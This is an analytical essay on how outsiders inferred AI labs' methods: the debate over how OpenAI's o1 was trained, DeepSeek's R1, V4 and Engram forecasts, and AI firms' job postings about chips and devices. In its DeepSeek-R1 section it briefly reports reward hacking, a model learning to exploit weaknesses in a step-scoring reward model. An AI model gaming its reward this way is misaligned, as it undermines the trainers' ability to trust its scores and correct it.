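| Guess and check | It writes many solutions and trains on those with the right answer | Very simple, and had worked in earlier research | No evidence that it teaches a model to plan or correct itself |
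| Process rewards | Scores for each step guide its solutions, and it trains on the successful ones | Guidance on steps is effective | May not be enough for planning |
| Search, as in AlphaZero | It explores trees of steps, and both the model and its guide learn from the results | The method behind a major success of reinforcement learning | Costly, complicated, and at odds with OpenAI's comments and with rumours |
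| Learning to correct | It trains on failed attempts followed by successful corrections | Teaches correction and planning in a single model | Complicated training and little evidence |

AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, learned by playing against itself. A program that plays Go can tell who won at the end, but a half-finished maths solution has no winner. One way to score it is to let the model finish it many times and count the successes:

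$$r(z_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{Ver}(y_n)$$

Here $z_t$ is the solution up to step $t$, $y_n$ is the answer reached on the $n$th attempt to finish it, and $\text{Ver}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If six of eight attempts succeed from one step but only one of eight succeeds from the next, the scores are 0.75 and 0.125, so the second step probably contains a mistake.

This saves people from labeling steps, but it uses a lot of compute. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) estimated that one training example made with this kind of tree search could take up to 20 million tokens and cost up to hundreds of dollars. A separate process reward model uses less compute because it learns to predict the scores.

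Outsiders were unsure how literally to take OpenAI's statements. A company representative had said that o1 was a "model" and "not a system", which counted against a separate program choosing between branches. In September Lambert had mentioned this remark but thought it might not be the whole story. *o1 a technical primer*, another analysis based on Rush's four suspects, similarly argued that OpenAI had never promised that the most straightforward interpretation of its words would be the right one.

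Rumours were even less help. Lambert recalled talk of Q* and Brown's team as reasons to believe OpenAI was using search, while Rush and Ritter listed rumours as a reason to doubt it.

### Why Lambert changed his mind

In a December 2024 Interconnects post, *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, Lambert rejected much of his earlier theory. He thought that o1 wrote one long chain of thought, and that OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This view ruled out two of Rush's suspects, process rewards and search, and left "guess and check" and "learning to correct".

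He first had to explain a chart from OpenAI that showed o1's scores rising with the compute it used on each answer. In September he had taken it as a sign that OpenAI could choose how many branches o1 explored. He now realised that a model writing a single chain could produce the same chart. OpenAI could have let o1 answer each problem many times, sorted the answers by length and plotted the average score for each group.

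Lambert's team at the Allen Institute for AI had also used a similar method to train its Tülu 3 models, rewarding only correct final answers. When the team trained the models for longer than was useful, they began writing phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one solution. OpenAI's published examples contained similar phrases, which many readers had taken as signs of tree search. The experiment showed that such phrases can appear without tree search.

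Despite the headline, the change was only partial. Lambert still thought OpenAI used other language models to find mistakes in some failed solutions and suggest how to continue, which he admitted was very close in spirit to process rewards. He added in a footnote that OpenAI might have used process rewards to create its first training examples.

"Psyop", military slang for a psychological operation, was also a strong word. Lambert wrote that OpenAI had presented o1 in a way that made people think it used search. But OpenAI had also said that o1 was a single model, and he had chosen not to take that literally. One reader commented that they had taken it literally in September and concluded that o1 wrote a single chain, but Lambert's posts then persuaded them that search was very possible.

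Later that month Lambert told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that almost everyone now agreed that the standard version of o1 followed one line of reasoning. This consensus was weaker evidence than it seemed, because two of the best-known analyses were not independent. Rush and Ritter had thanked Lambert for discussions, and Lambert credited Rush's lecture with helping him see the alternatives.

It wasn't universal either. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a guide to reproducing o1 published the same month, still described a process reward model as more likely than outcome rewards for maths and programming.

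### Evidence from DeepSeek and OpenAI

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it compared directly with o1, and explained how it had trained it. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described a first version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason entirely through reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model wrote 16 solutions. A program checked the final answers, or ran the code on test cases, and also rewarded the model for using the required format. The training procedure then compared each solution's reward, $r_i$, with the rewards of the whole group:

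$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose all 16 solutions have the right format and four have the right answer. The accuracy rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so each correct solution gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes everything in the correct solutions more likely and everything in the wrong ones less likely, without anyone having to judge the individual steps.

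R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American high-school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common.

DeepSeek had also tried process rewards and tree search early in the project, and neither worked well. Its researchers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. The model also learned to exploit weaknesses in the reward model, a problem known as *reward hacking*. Tree search was difficult because a sentence can continue in far more ways than a chess game. When the researchers limited the options, the model could get stuck on mediocre solutions, and the model that guided the search was hard to train.

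The researchers warned that their failures did not prove these methods could never work. They also found process reward models useful for choosing between finished answers or guiding a search, which is close to how OpenAI had used them in 2023. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) made a similar distinction, saying that step scores are better than checks against known answers for guiding search, but easier for a model to exploit.

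DeepSeek's results show that OpenAI could have built o1 without step rewards or tree search, but not that it did. They would be even weaker evidence of how o1 was built if R1 had learned to reason from o1 outputs that ended up in its pretraining data. DeepSeek tested for this by similarly training a maths model released in August 2024, before o1. That model also improved greatly, so the method does not seem to depend on copying o1.

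The three OpenAI researchers in the Sequoia Capital interview gave more direct evidence, though they could not discuss everything. Ilge Akkaya said that reinforcement learning had trained the o1 models to think. Brown said the team had wondered how to make a model notice its mistakes and change course, then tried letting it think for longer, at least as a baseline. The abilities they wanted appeared almost by themselves. According to Lightman, Brown kept asking, "Why don't we let the model think for longer?"

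Lightman's account is useful because his paper had been an important part of Lambert's theory. He said that his team had built specialised systems for maths, and that a precursor to o1 then scored higher than all of them. He did not describe o1 as a larger version of his 2023 work, though he also didn't say whether the specialised systems included process reward models.

"Trained by reinforcement learning" does not rule out some use of step scores. Lambert told Lee it was still possible that OpenAI had used tree search to prepare training examples. He also said people thought o1 pro, a more expensive version, might write several complete answers and compare them.

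The connection between Q* and o1 is also uncertain. In September 2024, Interconnects described Q* as an earlier method that used tree search to find good solutions. On this theory, OpenAI used those solutions to train a model called Strawberry, which became the core of o1. If so, Lambert's first guess may have been right about Q* but wrong about o1.

### A team that acted on the inference

While others debated how o1 worked, a group led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University tried to build something like it. *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the group's first four weeks of work, which began the day OpenAI released the preview.

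They started with the eight examples of o1's reasoning that OpenAI had published. They counted words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and asked two doctoral students in mathematics to map the reasoning. It looked to them like a tree search in which the model backed out of bad branches. They thought they needed a process reward model to identify the bad steps if they were to imitate this.

The team considered several ways to produce such reasoning, including having two models debate and recording how people solve problems. It mainly built trees of solution steps and scored each step. It then turned each tree into a continuous text that included the wrong turns, and had a language model explain what had gone wrong. The team called training on these texts "journey learning". With only 327 examples, journey learning raised the scores of two versions of a small model on a set of competition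 problems by about eight percentage points more than training on direct solutions did.

Qin and colleagues believed they had decoded the most crucial component of o1, though they admitted they lacked the evidence to verify their explanation of how its reasoning worked. Their experiment showed that training a model on mistakes and their corrections can improve it. It could not show that OpenAI had produced o1's training examples the same way, because many methods raise maths scores.

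By late November the team had turned to *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. In the second part of *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) still considered tree search one of the most effective ways to create long reasoning, but distillation required fewer resources. After training on tens of thousands of solutions from o1, a much larger model than the team had used before solved 13 of 30 AIME problems. The o1 preview solved 12 and o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, solved 21.

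The one-problem lead over o1-preview means very little. More importantly, distillation let the team imitate o1 without learning how OpenAI had trained it. Huang and colleagues warned that other groups were doing the same without admitting it. So a rival that matches a secret model's scores may not have discovered its method.

The team might also have rejected the simpler method if it had tried it first, because its early experiments used a model with 7 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek's own early attempts at reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. Larger models did improve, and so did the 7-billion-parameter maths model in DeepSeek's later test. A small laboratory could easily have picked the wrong starting model and concluded that the method didn't work.

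### Why the field was easier to infer than the method

The table scores the main inferences. "Public" means that OpenAI had already announced the answer.

| Inference | Field | Method | Purpose | Scale | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert, November 2023: Q* trains a model on trees of scored reasoning steps | Right | Partly right | Right | Not settled | No claim |
| Interconnects, September 2024: o1 learned from step rewards and chooses between steps as it answers | Public | Partly right | Public | Not settled | Public |
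| Qin and colleagues, October 2024: o1 learned from complete explorations, including mistakes | Public | Partly right | Public | No claim | Public |
| *Scaling of Search and Learning*, December 2024: o1 probably learned from step rewards | Public | Probably wrong | Public | No claim | Public |
| Interconnects, December 2024: o1 writes one chain and learned from checkable answers | Public | Probably right | Public | No claim | Public |

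Lambert deserves only modest credit for guessing the project's field and purpose in 2023, because Lightman had openly described a team trying to improve language models' reasoning, and the leak had mentioned maths. Reuters had also reported that OpenAI had merged its "Math Gen" and "Code Gen" teams into a group working on reasoning.

His first theory was right about the reinforcement learning on long reasoning, the training signal that did not depend on people labelling each step, and the large amount of compute. The trees and the step scores, which came most directly from the published papers, are doubtful.

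OpenAI's paper accurately reported that its researchers had used process reward models mainly to choose between finished solutions. Lambert reasonably assumed that OpenAI would go on to use them for training, but a laboratory can publish one approach and then find a better one. OpenAI had also given away 800,000 of its step labels, which might have been a sign that it did not see them as its main advantage.

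Rush and Ritter's examples of guess and check, the simpler answer, included several papers published before the leak. Many outsiders preferred another published method, which OpenAI had written about and which seemed to fit the name Q*.

The later code name, Strawberry, shows that a code name can reveal little about a project. When it leaked, many people assumed it referred to a popular joke about language models failing to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Brown told Sequoia Capital that this was a coincidence. As far as Lightman knew, somebody had needed a code name while somebody in the room was eating strawberries.

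Lambert told Lee that the research firm SemiAnalysis had reported about 10 million training problems for o1. Lambert also guessed that the share of compute spent on training after pretraining would rise from 1–5% to about 40%. Neither figure came from OpenAI, so guesses about scale are still hard to check.

Lambert gave no date for a product in his 2023 post, and his later comments give conflicting impressions of how predictable o1 had been. In September 2024 he wrote that people had seen the release coming "from quite far away". Three months later he told Lee that o1 was the year's best example of something unexpected.

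## Predicting DeepSeek's next model from its papers, 2026

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 paper helped outsiders understand o1, has published far more about its methods than OpenAI. Around New Year 2026 it released papers on two new model components, called mHC and Engram. People were expecting its next large model, V4, within weeks, and many concluded that it would contain both. V4 came out in April with a detailed technical report, which makes those forecasts easy to check. V4 used mHC but not Engram, which DeepSeek first used in V4.1-Flash in September.

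### mHC: mixing signals without amplifying them

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Nearly all such models add each layer's output to its input:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the list of numbers that enters layer $l$, and $F(x_l)$ is what the layer computes from it. This *residual connection* lets information from an early layer reach a late one unchanged, which makes deep models much easier to train.

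In 2024 researchers at ByteDance proposed replacing the single stream of numbers with several parallel ones, which the model learns to mix between layers. These *hyper-connections* improve results, but the mixing can amplify the signal. A 10% increase at each of 60 layers multiplies it by about 300. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports amplification of up to 3,000 times in a 27-billion-parameter model whose training became unstable after about 12,000 steps.

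Their solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), limits how the streams can mix. The mixing weights form a square table in which no number is negative and every row and column adds up to 1. Suppose two streams carry the values 10 and 4:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 10 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 8.8 \\ 5.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The streams have exchanged information, but their total is still 14. Multiplying tables of this kind gives another table of the same kind, so the mixing cannot inflate the total however many layers the model has. The software produces such a table by making the learned weights positive, then rescaling the columns and rows in turn until each adds up to nearly 1. With four streams, mHC made training take 6.7% longer.

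### Engram: looking up familiar phrases

DeepSeek's models use a design called *mixture of experts*. Each layer contains many small networks, the "experts", and only a few of them process any one token. A model's size is therefore described by two numbers, its total parameters and the *active* parameters it uses for each token. V4's predecessor, V3, had 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active.

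Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, argued that these models waste effort on familiar phrases. Whenever "New York City" appears, the model has to work out again, over several layers, that the three words are one name. Engram stores such patterns in large tables. It takes the last few tokens, ignores differences such as capital letters, and uses a fixed formula to convert them into row numbers. It then reads those rows and decides how much weight to give what it finds:

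$$\alpha = \sigma\left(\frac{h \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $h$ represents the context so far and $k$ comes from the stored entry. Both are lists of $d$ numbers, rescaled to a standard size, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the stored content by $\alpha$ before adding it. If a phrase has a different meaning in this context, or two phrases share a row, $\alpha$ should fall towards 0 and the entry will have little effect.

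The row numbers depend only on the text, so the computer can fetch the entries in advance from ordinary memory, which is much more plentiful than the memory on AI chips. Keeping a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory slowed the model by less than 3%.

Cheng and colleagues also tested how to divide a model's inactive parameters between experts and memory, and found that giving 20 to 25% to memory worked best. A 27-billion-parameter model with Engram beat one of the same size without it by 3.4 points on a test of general knowledge and 5 points on a test of reasoning. Engram also raised the score from 84.2 to 97 on a test of retrieving several facts from a long text.

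### The forecasts

The expected launch date came from insiders. On 9 January 2026 The Information reported that V4 would come out in February and would be strong at coding, according to Sharma's Reuters summary, *DeepSeek to launch new AI model focused on coding in February* (2026). CGTN's *DeepSeek to launch coding-focused AI model, the Information reports* (2026) gave the date as mid-February and added that V4 had beaten rival models in DeepSeek's own coding tests. DeepSeek declined to comment on the launch date, according to The Star's *DeepSeek stays mum on next AI model release* (2026).

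The Engram paper appeared a few days after the first of these reports, and readers quickly connected it with V4. Li described the paper in *DeepSeek V4 update* as "widely viewed as an early look at the architecture". GMI Cloud, a cloud-computing company, called the mHC paper, the Engram paper and the report on DeepSeek's V3.2 model "Three Papers, One System".

Other forecasts were more specific. Introl's *DeepSeek V4 Targets Coding Dominance with Mid-February Launch*, from a firm that installs AI hardware, predicted both components, more than 700 billion parameters with about 40 billion active, and a launch around 17 February, the Lunar New Year. It supported the date by citing R1's release a week before the previous Lunar New Year, but one earlier launch is weak evidence of a pattern. On 14 February, Digital Applied's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) predicted about 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion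 of them active, and the ability to read a million tokens at once, which DeepSeek had already begun testing with users.

V4 did not appear in February. Around early March, the newsletter Recode China AI's *DeepSeek’s Next Move* expected V4 to launch "this week" and to use mHC, Engram and DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a technique from V3.2. It also repeated a *Financial Times* report that V4 would generate pictures and video. V4 did not launch that week either. Tech Jacks Solutions' *DeepSeek V4 Delays Continue, Engram Architecture Paper Reveals What's Being Built* counted three missed launch windows but still treated the Engram paper as the clearest public sign of V4's design. On 3 April, The Information wrote that V4 would launch "likely in the next few weeks".

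These forecasts were not independent. Introl cited The Information for the date, and most of the writers had read the same two papers or articles about them. Digital Applied expanded mHC as "Modified Hopfield Continuum", a name that almost certainly did not come from the paper.

### What V4 contained

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April (Gordon, *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, 2026). The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two models, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash.

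| Feature | Forecast | V4, April 2026 | V4.1-Flash, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mHC | Yes | Yes | Yes, revised |
| Engram | Yes | No | Yes |
| Total parameters | About 1 trillion, or over 700 billion | 1.6 trillion (Pro), 284 billion (Flash) | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in Engram |
| Active parameters | 32 or 40 billion | 49 billion (Pro), 13 billion (Flash) | 8 billion when reading, 16 billion when writing |
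| Images | Generates pictures and video | Text only | Reads images, writes text |
| Launch | Mid-February, then early March | 24 April | 10 September |

Digital Applied's figures for V4-Pro were more than a third too low, but it correctly forecast that about 3% of the parameters would be active. Introl's "700B+" was technically correct only because it set no upper limit. Introl also relayed a report that V4 would come in a flagship and a lighter version, which proved correct.

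The forecasters missed V4's main innovation, a new form of *attention*, the part of a model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. The model stores a record of each earlier token, so storage and computation grow with the length of the text. Some of V4's layers combine the records of neighbouring tokens into one and use only the most relevant combined records. Others combine many more tokens into each record but use all the records. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation as V3.2 for each new token and 10% as much storage.

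Digital Applied correctly predicted the million-token limit but thought Engram would make it practical by letting the model look up earlier parts of a user's text. Engram's tables hold patterns learned in training, not the user's text. A scorer who checked only the limit would give Digital Applied too much credit.

A paper that DeepSeek published in February 2025 contained a public clue to V4's new attention design. Recode China AI described the paper's method as combining compressed tokens, a selection of important tokens and a window of recent ones. V4 arranges the same three ingredients differently. Forecasters had some reason to overlook the paper, because DeepSeek had since moved to a simpler method in V3.2.

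The insiders' claim about coding was too optimistic. V4-Pro solved 80.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software bugs. In January, Introl had reported a score of 80.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. On 30 tasks from DeepSeek's own engineering work, V4-Pro got 67% and Opus 4.5 got 70%.

### Was Engram's absence predictable?

The two papers gave different impressions of how ready the ideas were. Xie and colleagues wrote that "in-house large-scale training" showed mHC working at scale, while Cheng and colleagues called their work a "preliminary exploration".

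Cheng and colleagues had also run most of their Engram experiments on models that used mHC. This was good evidence that DeepSeek's researchers already treated mHC as standard, but little evidence about whether V4 would include Engram, since each can work without the other.

The expected launch date was another reason to doubt that V4 would include Engram. A laboratory normally settles a model's basic design before pretraining, which for V4-Pro covered 33 trillion tokens. If V4 had been due in mid-February, its pretraining would probably have been nearly finished when the Engram paper came out in January. V4 could have included Engram only if DeepSeek had committed to it well before publishing the paper. That was possible, because papers usually describe earlier work, but it was hard to reconcile with the word "preliminary".

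Some evidence pointed the other way. Cheng and colleagues expected conditional memory, their term for what Engram does, to be "indispensable" to the next generation of models. The published tests of mHC went no higher than 27 billion parameters, the same size as the larger Engram tests. Recode China AI also reported that programmers had found references to Engram in DeepSeek's public code, alongside an unidentified "Model1" that might be V4. Those references may have been real but misleading, since code for the next model can sit beside code for a later one.

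A careful reader could therefore have put the chance of mHC at 90% and of Engram at 50%. The chance of both would then have been at most 50%, yet many forecasts presented the pair as V4's known design. Forecasts of single components did better. TIMEWELL, a Japanese AI training and consulting company, quoted the analyst Lian Jye Su as saying that new models would "almost certainly" use mHC. *Is DeepSeek V4 Really Launching Next Week?*, by Old Zhang's AI Learning, highlighted three newly revealed components (mHC, sparse attention and a faster way of running the experts), and V4 had some form of each.

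DeepSeek may have left Engram out because it would have added risk and complexity. In their closing section on future work, the researchers wrote that they had kept many already tested components "to minimize risk", and that these had made the design relatively complex. They planned to explore "more sparse embedding modules", and cited the Engram paper as an example.

### Engram's arrival in V4.1-Flash

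DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash on 10 September, almost eight months after the Engram paper. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes two Engram modules, in the second and fifteenth of the model's 40 layers. Each module looks up runs of two, three and four tokens, with eight tables for each length. A table has about 16 million rows of 256 numbers, so the total is

$$2 \times 3 \times 8 \times 16 \text{ million} \times 256 \approx 197 \text{ billion}$$

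which agrees with DeepSeek's figure of 196 billion to within rounding. That is 26% of all the model's parameters, close to the share that Cheng and colleagues had recommended for memory.

The January paper was a very good guide to the design, though DeepSeek made two changes. It removed a small processing step whose benefit did not justify the complexity, and it trained the tables in a new way because the usual method needed too much memory. The second change suggests that Engram was harder to use in a large model than it appeared from the paper.

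The forecasters were right about DeepSeek's direction but wrong about timing. They had predicted that V4 would contain Engram, and it did not. Treating September as a full success would mean that any later model could fulfill a forecast about a company's next one.

The table marks the field as "public" because DeepSeek was obviously building another language model.

| Inference | Field | Method | Purpose | Scale | Timing |
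|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Information, 9 January: V4 will be strong at coding and come out in February | Public | No claim | Right | No claim | Wrong |
| Introl, January: mHC and Engram, over 700 billion parameters, about 17 February | Public | Partly right | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
| Digital Applied, 14 February: mHC and Engram, 1 trillion parameters with 32 billion active | Public | Partly right | Right | Wrong (too small) | No claim |
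| Recode China AI, about early March: mHC and Engram, with pictures and video, "this week" | Public | Partly right | Partly right | No claim | Wrong |
| The Information, 3 April: V4 will come out within a few weeks | Public | No claim | No claim | No claim | Right |

Reports that V4 would generate pictures and video were wrong, and V4.1-Flash can only read images, not generate them. Recode China AI had thought the reports plausible partly because of DeepSeek's papers on a model that reads scanned documents. Those papers showed an interest in images, but they were not evidence that V4 would generate them.

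### Summaries that put Engram in V4

Some accounts written after V4's release still described Engram as part of the model. *DeepSeek V4* (bayesiansapien, 2026) gave the correct sizes for both models but listed Engram as one of three architectural innovations. ai-grow's *DeepSeek-V4 Deep Dive* called V4 the first flagship model to use Engram and dated the Engram paper to February. Both writers probably mixed facts from the release with older articles that had predicted V4 would use Engram.

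Anyone who scored the forecasts from these summaries would conclude that both components were in V4. The error is hard to spot because the surrounding details are accurate, and it makes forecasts that writers had only repeated look confirmed. Dates don't always help either. The bayesiansapien page is dated 24 April, the day V4 was released, but its list of raw material includes files dated 25 and 27 April.

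Other secondary accounts got it right. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* described the actual architecture, with mHC and the new attention. PulseAugur's *DeepSeek's V4 model omits Engram memory module, sparking debate and new research*, a machine-written summary, covered a Chinese article that called Engram's absence V4's biggest regret. But a reader who didn't know the answer would have had trouble telling which accounts were right.

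Even the V4 report could mislead someone who searched it carelessly. It cites both the mHC and Engram papers, so a program that counted citations would treat them alike. The scorer has to read the sentences around the citations to learn that mHC was part of the model and Engram was an idea for later. V4's first few layers also use a fixed formula to choose experts for each token, which sounds like Engram but involves no stored memory.

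Scorers can check predictions about V4 against the report DeepSeek published. For older cases, they often have only retellings, such as the story that German officials misread American silence about insecticides, and cannot easily tell whether a later writer added the detail that made an inference look right or wrong.

### Why this was an easy case

DeepSeek was fairly open about its plans for V4's design. It published the mHC and Engram papers under the names of its researchers, including its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and said both ideas were meant for future models. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *DeepSeek Signals Next AI Model Direction With New Training Research* noted in January that the company's papers had "often foreshadowed" the design of its later models.

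A forecaster could have predicted V4's components about as well by simply assuming that DeepSeek's next model would use whatever the lab had just published. That assumption predicts mHC and Engram but misses the new attention mechanism, as most of the forecasts did. The forecasts' long explanations of how the papers fitted together added little accuracy.

The forecasts were much worse on what DeepSeek had not published, including V4's size and launch date. Earlier reports said DeepSeek had postponed V4 from the first half of 2025, which was a good reason to distrust any new date. The Information's insiders were off by about ten weeks in January but right in April, three weeks before the launch.

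The same approach would have worked badly on a company that wanted to mislead its rivals or published only its less important ideas. With DeepSeek, readers could safely assume that a paper described an idea the company was seriously considering. They still had to work out whether it would be ready for the next model, which most didn't try to do.

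## What AI companies' job advertisements gave away

DeepSeek publishes so much of its research that outsiders could study parts of its next model in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic publish far less, but they still have to describe their job openings publicly. In 2026 Epoch AI, the research group that archives these two companies' advertisements, published one study of job postings at four Western laboratories and another at six Chinese firms. Several of the inferences can now be checked against later events.

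### What Epoch AI found

Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined the jobs that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were advertising in early March. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the largest group was sales and related work. Its share of open roles had risen in a year from 18% to 28% at OpenAI and from 17% to 31% at Anthropic. Research made up only 7% of OpenAI's openings and 12% of Anthropic's. OpenAI had 21 openings connected with designing its own chips, or 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings overall and about 50 in research.

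Research can make up a small share of a company's job openings even if it isn't shrinking. If a company with 50 research openings out of 250, or 20%, advertises another 450 sales jobs, the research share falls to about 7%, although the company wants as many new researchers as before.

Denain and Hutcheson thought the advertisements were most informative about new ventures. OpenAI had 15 openings for a consumer device and seven in robotics, some of which involved training robots in simulation. DeepMind had two for glasses that mix digital images with the wearer's surroundings, and nine in robotics, which suggested it was working on a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. But a laboratory might hire the same roboticists for long-term research as for a product, so these advertisements were better evidence of which field a laboratory was working in than of what it planned to do there.

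Comparing companies is also hard because some advertise more openly than others. xAI had 27 openings for people to produce or label training data, while the other three had none. Denain and Hutcheson point out that the others also depend on this work, but tend to outsource it or recruit for it less visibly.

In the second study, *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) read advertisements from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. They asked, among other things, whether Chinese companies still depended on chips from Nvidia, the American market leader. ByteDance wanted an engineer to speed up its language models using CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, but in another advertisement it preferred applicants who knew Chinese chips, including Huawei's. Z.ai told applicants that it had trained an image model entirely on Chinese chips.

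Technical requirements like these are good evidence, because an employer who asks for the wrong skills gets the wrong applicants. They show that ByteDance used Nvidia chips for something, but not how many it had or what share of its work ran on them. Wu and colleagues guessed that Chinese laboratories often used domestic chips to run finished models but rarely to pretrain large ones. Z.ai's image model fits that guess, since it had 16 billion parameters and was probably 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest Chinese models.

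Financial accounts offered a partial check on the method. Most of Z.ai's sales and marketing openings were for selling to businesses, while most of MiniMax's were in marketing. In 2025 Z.ai earned 73.7% of its revenue from running models on its customers' own computers, and MiniMax earned about 70% from consumer products. The advertisements therefore matched what the companies were already doing, but predicting something a company has not yet done is harder.

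### OpenAI's chip and its unreleased device

On 24 June 2026, OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running language models (OpenAI, 2026). The 21 job openings had been a reliable sign of a serious chip effort, but they did not reveal a secret, because OpenAI had announced its partnership with Broadcom in October 2025.

The advertisements were also rather late evidence. OpenAI said the chip took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Working samples existed by June, so the design work must have begun by September 2025. The factory would also have needed time to make them, so the design was probably finished, or nearly so, when Denain and Hutcheson counted the openings in March. Many of the new recruits were presumably going to work on production or on later chips, since OpenAI planned several generations.

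The device is a better test, because OpenAI had said that it was making hardware but not what kind. Denain and Hutcheson combined details from several advertisements and inferred that it was a portable device with a camera and its own AI chip. One job involved imaging systems for a battery-powered portable device, another involved running AI models on the device itself, and a third mentioned custom chips. Two openings in Singapore suggested that OpenAI was moving towards manufacturing.

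Anyone reading the advertisements in March could already have known to look for a camera. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) cites a February report by The Information that OpenAI's first device would be a smart speaker with a camera, due in early 2027.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* that Bloomberg in July described OpenAI's first device as a screenless speaker with a camera, a battery and parts that move by themselves. The camera and battery match the inference, but nothing in the advertisements, as Denain and Hutcheson described them, pointed to a speaker or moving parts.

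*Not just one* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then said the company was building a "family of devices". This makes it harder to judge whether the inference was right, because the camera could belong to one product and the custom chip to another. In that case, Denain and Hutcheson had described a device that OpenAI was never building. Readers of Apple's car patents had a similar problem.

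Brockman said the devices were "coming soon" but gave no date. In late November, *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device* (Edwards, 2026) still described the device as a future product, so nobody outside OpenAI could yet check whether it had its own AI chip.

### Anthropic had no chip jobs, then a chip team

Denain and Hutcheson found no chip-design openings at Anthropic in March and wrote that the company was not developing its own chips. It was instead hiring people to supervise data centres that outside firms would design and build. This was probably true at the time but was out of date within five months.

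In April Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering designing chips. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Explores Custom AI Chip Development*, the company had not settled on a design or formed a dedicated team, and might still decide only to buy chips. Anthropic's *Join our team*, a copy of its vacancy list from 23 April, contains jobs for engineers who make models run well on Google's and other companies' chips, but no job title for designing new ones, so the job titles offer no support for the Reuters report.

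In early July The Information reported that Anthropic was talking to Samsung about manufacturing a chip. *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (Constantin, 2026) described the project as still at an early stage. Anthropic had also hired Clive Chan, who helped build OpenAI's chip programme. The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude* treats the hire as a sign that the company had moved from considering chips to developing them.

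On 5 August Anthropic confirmed that it was building a team to design chips for its Claude models. It gave no timetable and said it would keep using chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to The Standard's *Anthropic to build in house chip design team for Claude hire engineers*. The job advertisement that reporters noticed came with the confirmation, about four months after the first press report, so it gave no early warning.

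Anthropic (2026) told applicants for its chip team that they would be "one of a small number of people covering a large surface", and listed three areas of chip design it was recruiting for. In another advertisement, it sought a manager to take chips from first plans to mass production. Together, the advertisements suggested a small team that intended to manufacture chips. A report in November put the team at 15 people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude’s Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026).

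A third advertisement showed that Anthropic planned to build simulations in which Claude could learn to test chip designs, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026). Three months later, The Information reported that Claude was already speeding up the team's engineering and design work. SiliconANGLE also guessed that the chip would mainly run finished models, as OpenAI's does. That seems only half right, since 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic is using Claude to design its own AI chips* (2026) says the chips are also for training Claude.

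The lack of chip job advertisements in March was weak evidence about August, because a company that is still deciding has no team to recruit for and so looks just like one that isn't interested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company like Anthropic has a 30% chance of starting a chip team within six months. If 80% of the companies that will start one in that time have not yet advertised, and none of the others advertise, finding no advertisements lowers the chance only to 26%.

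### DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia

Wu and colleagues found that several Chinese start-ups were building data centres as well as renting computers from larger companies. MiniMax was hiring someone to help build its own data centres, Moonshot was recruiting for a mixture of rented and self-built computing, and DeepSeek had an opening for data-centre work in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China.

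*DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications* (Tao, 2026) reported in September that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in a data centre under construction in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. The article appeared in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, and relied on a Chinese business newspaper for this information. If the report is accurate, the advertisement had pointed to the right region about three months earlier, but had not revealed that the site might become one of the largest known clusters of Chinese AI chips.

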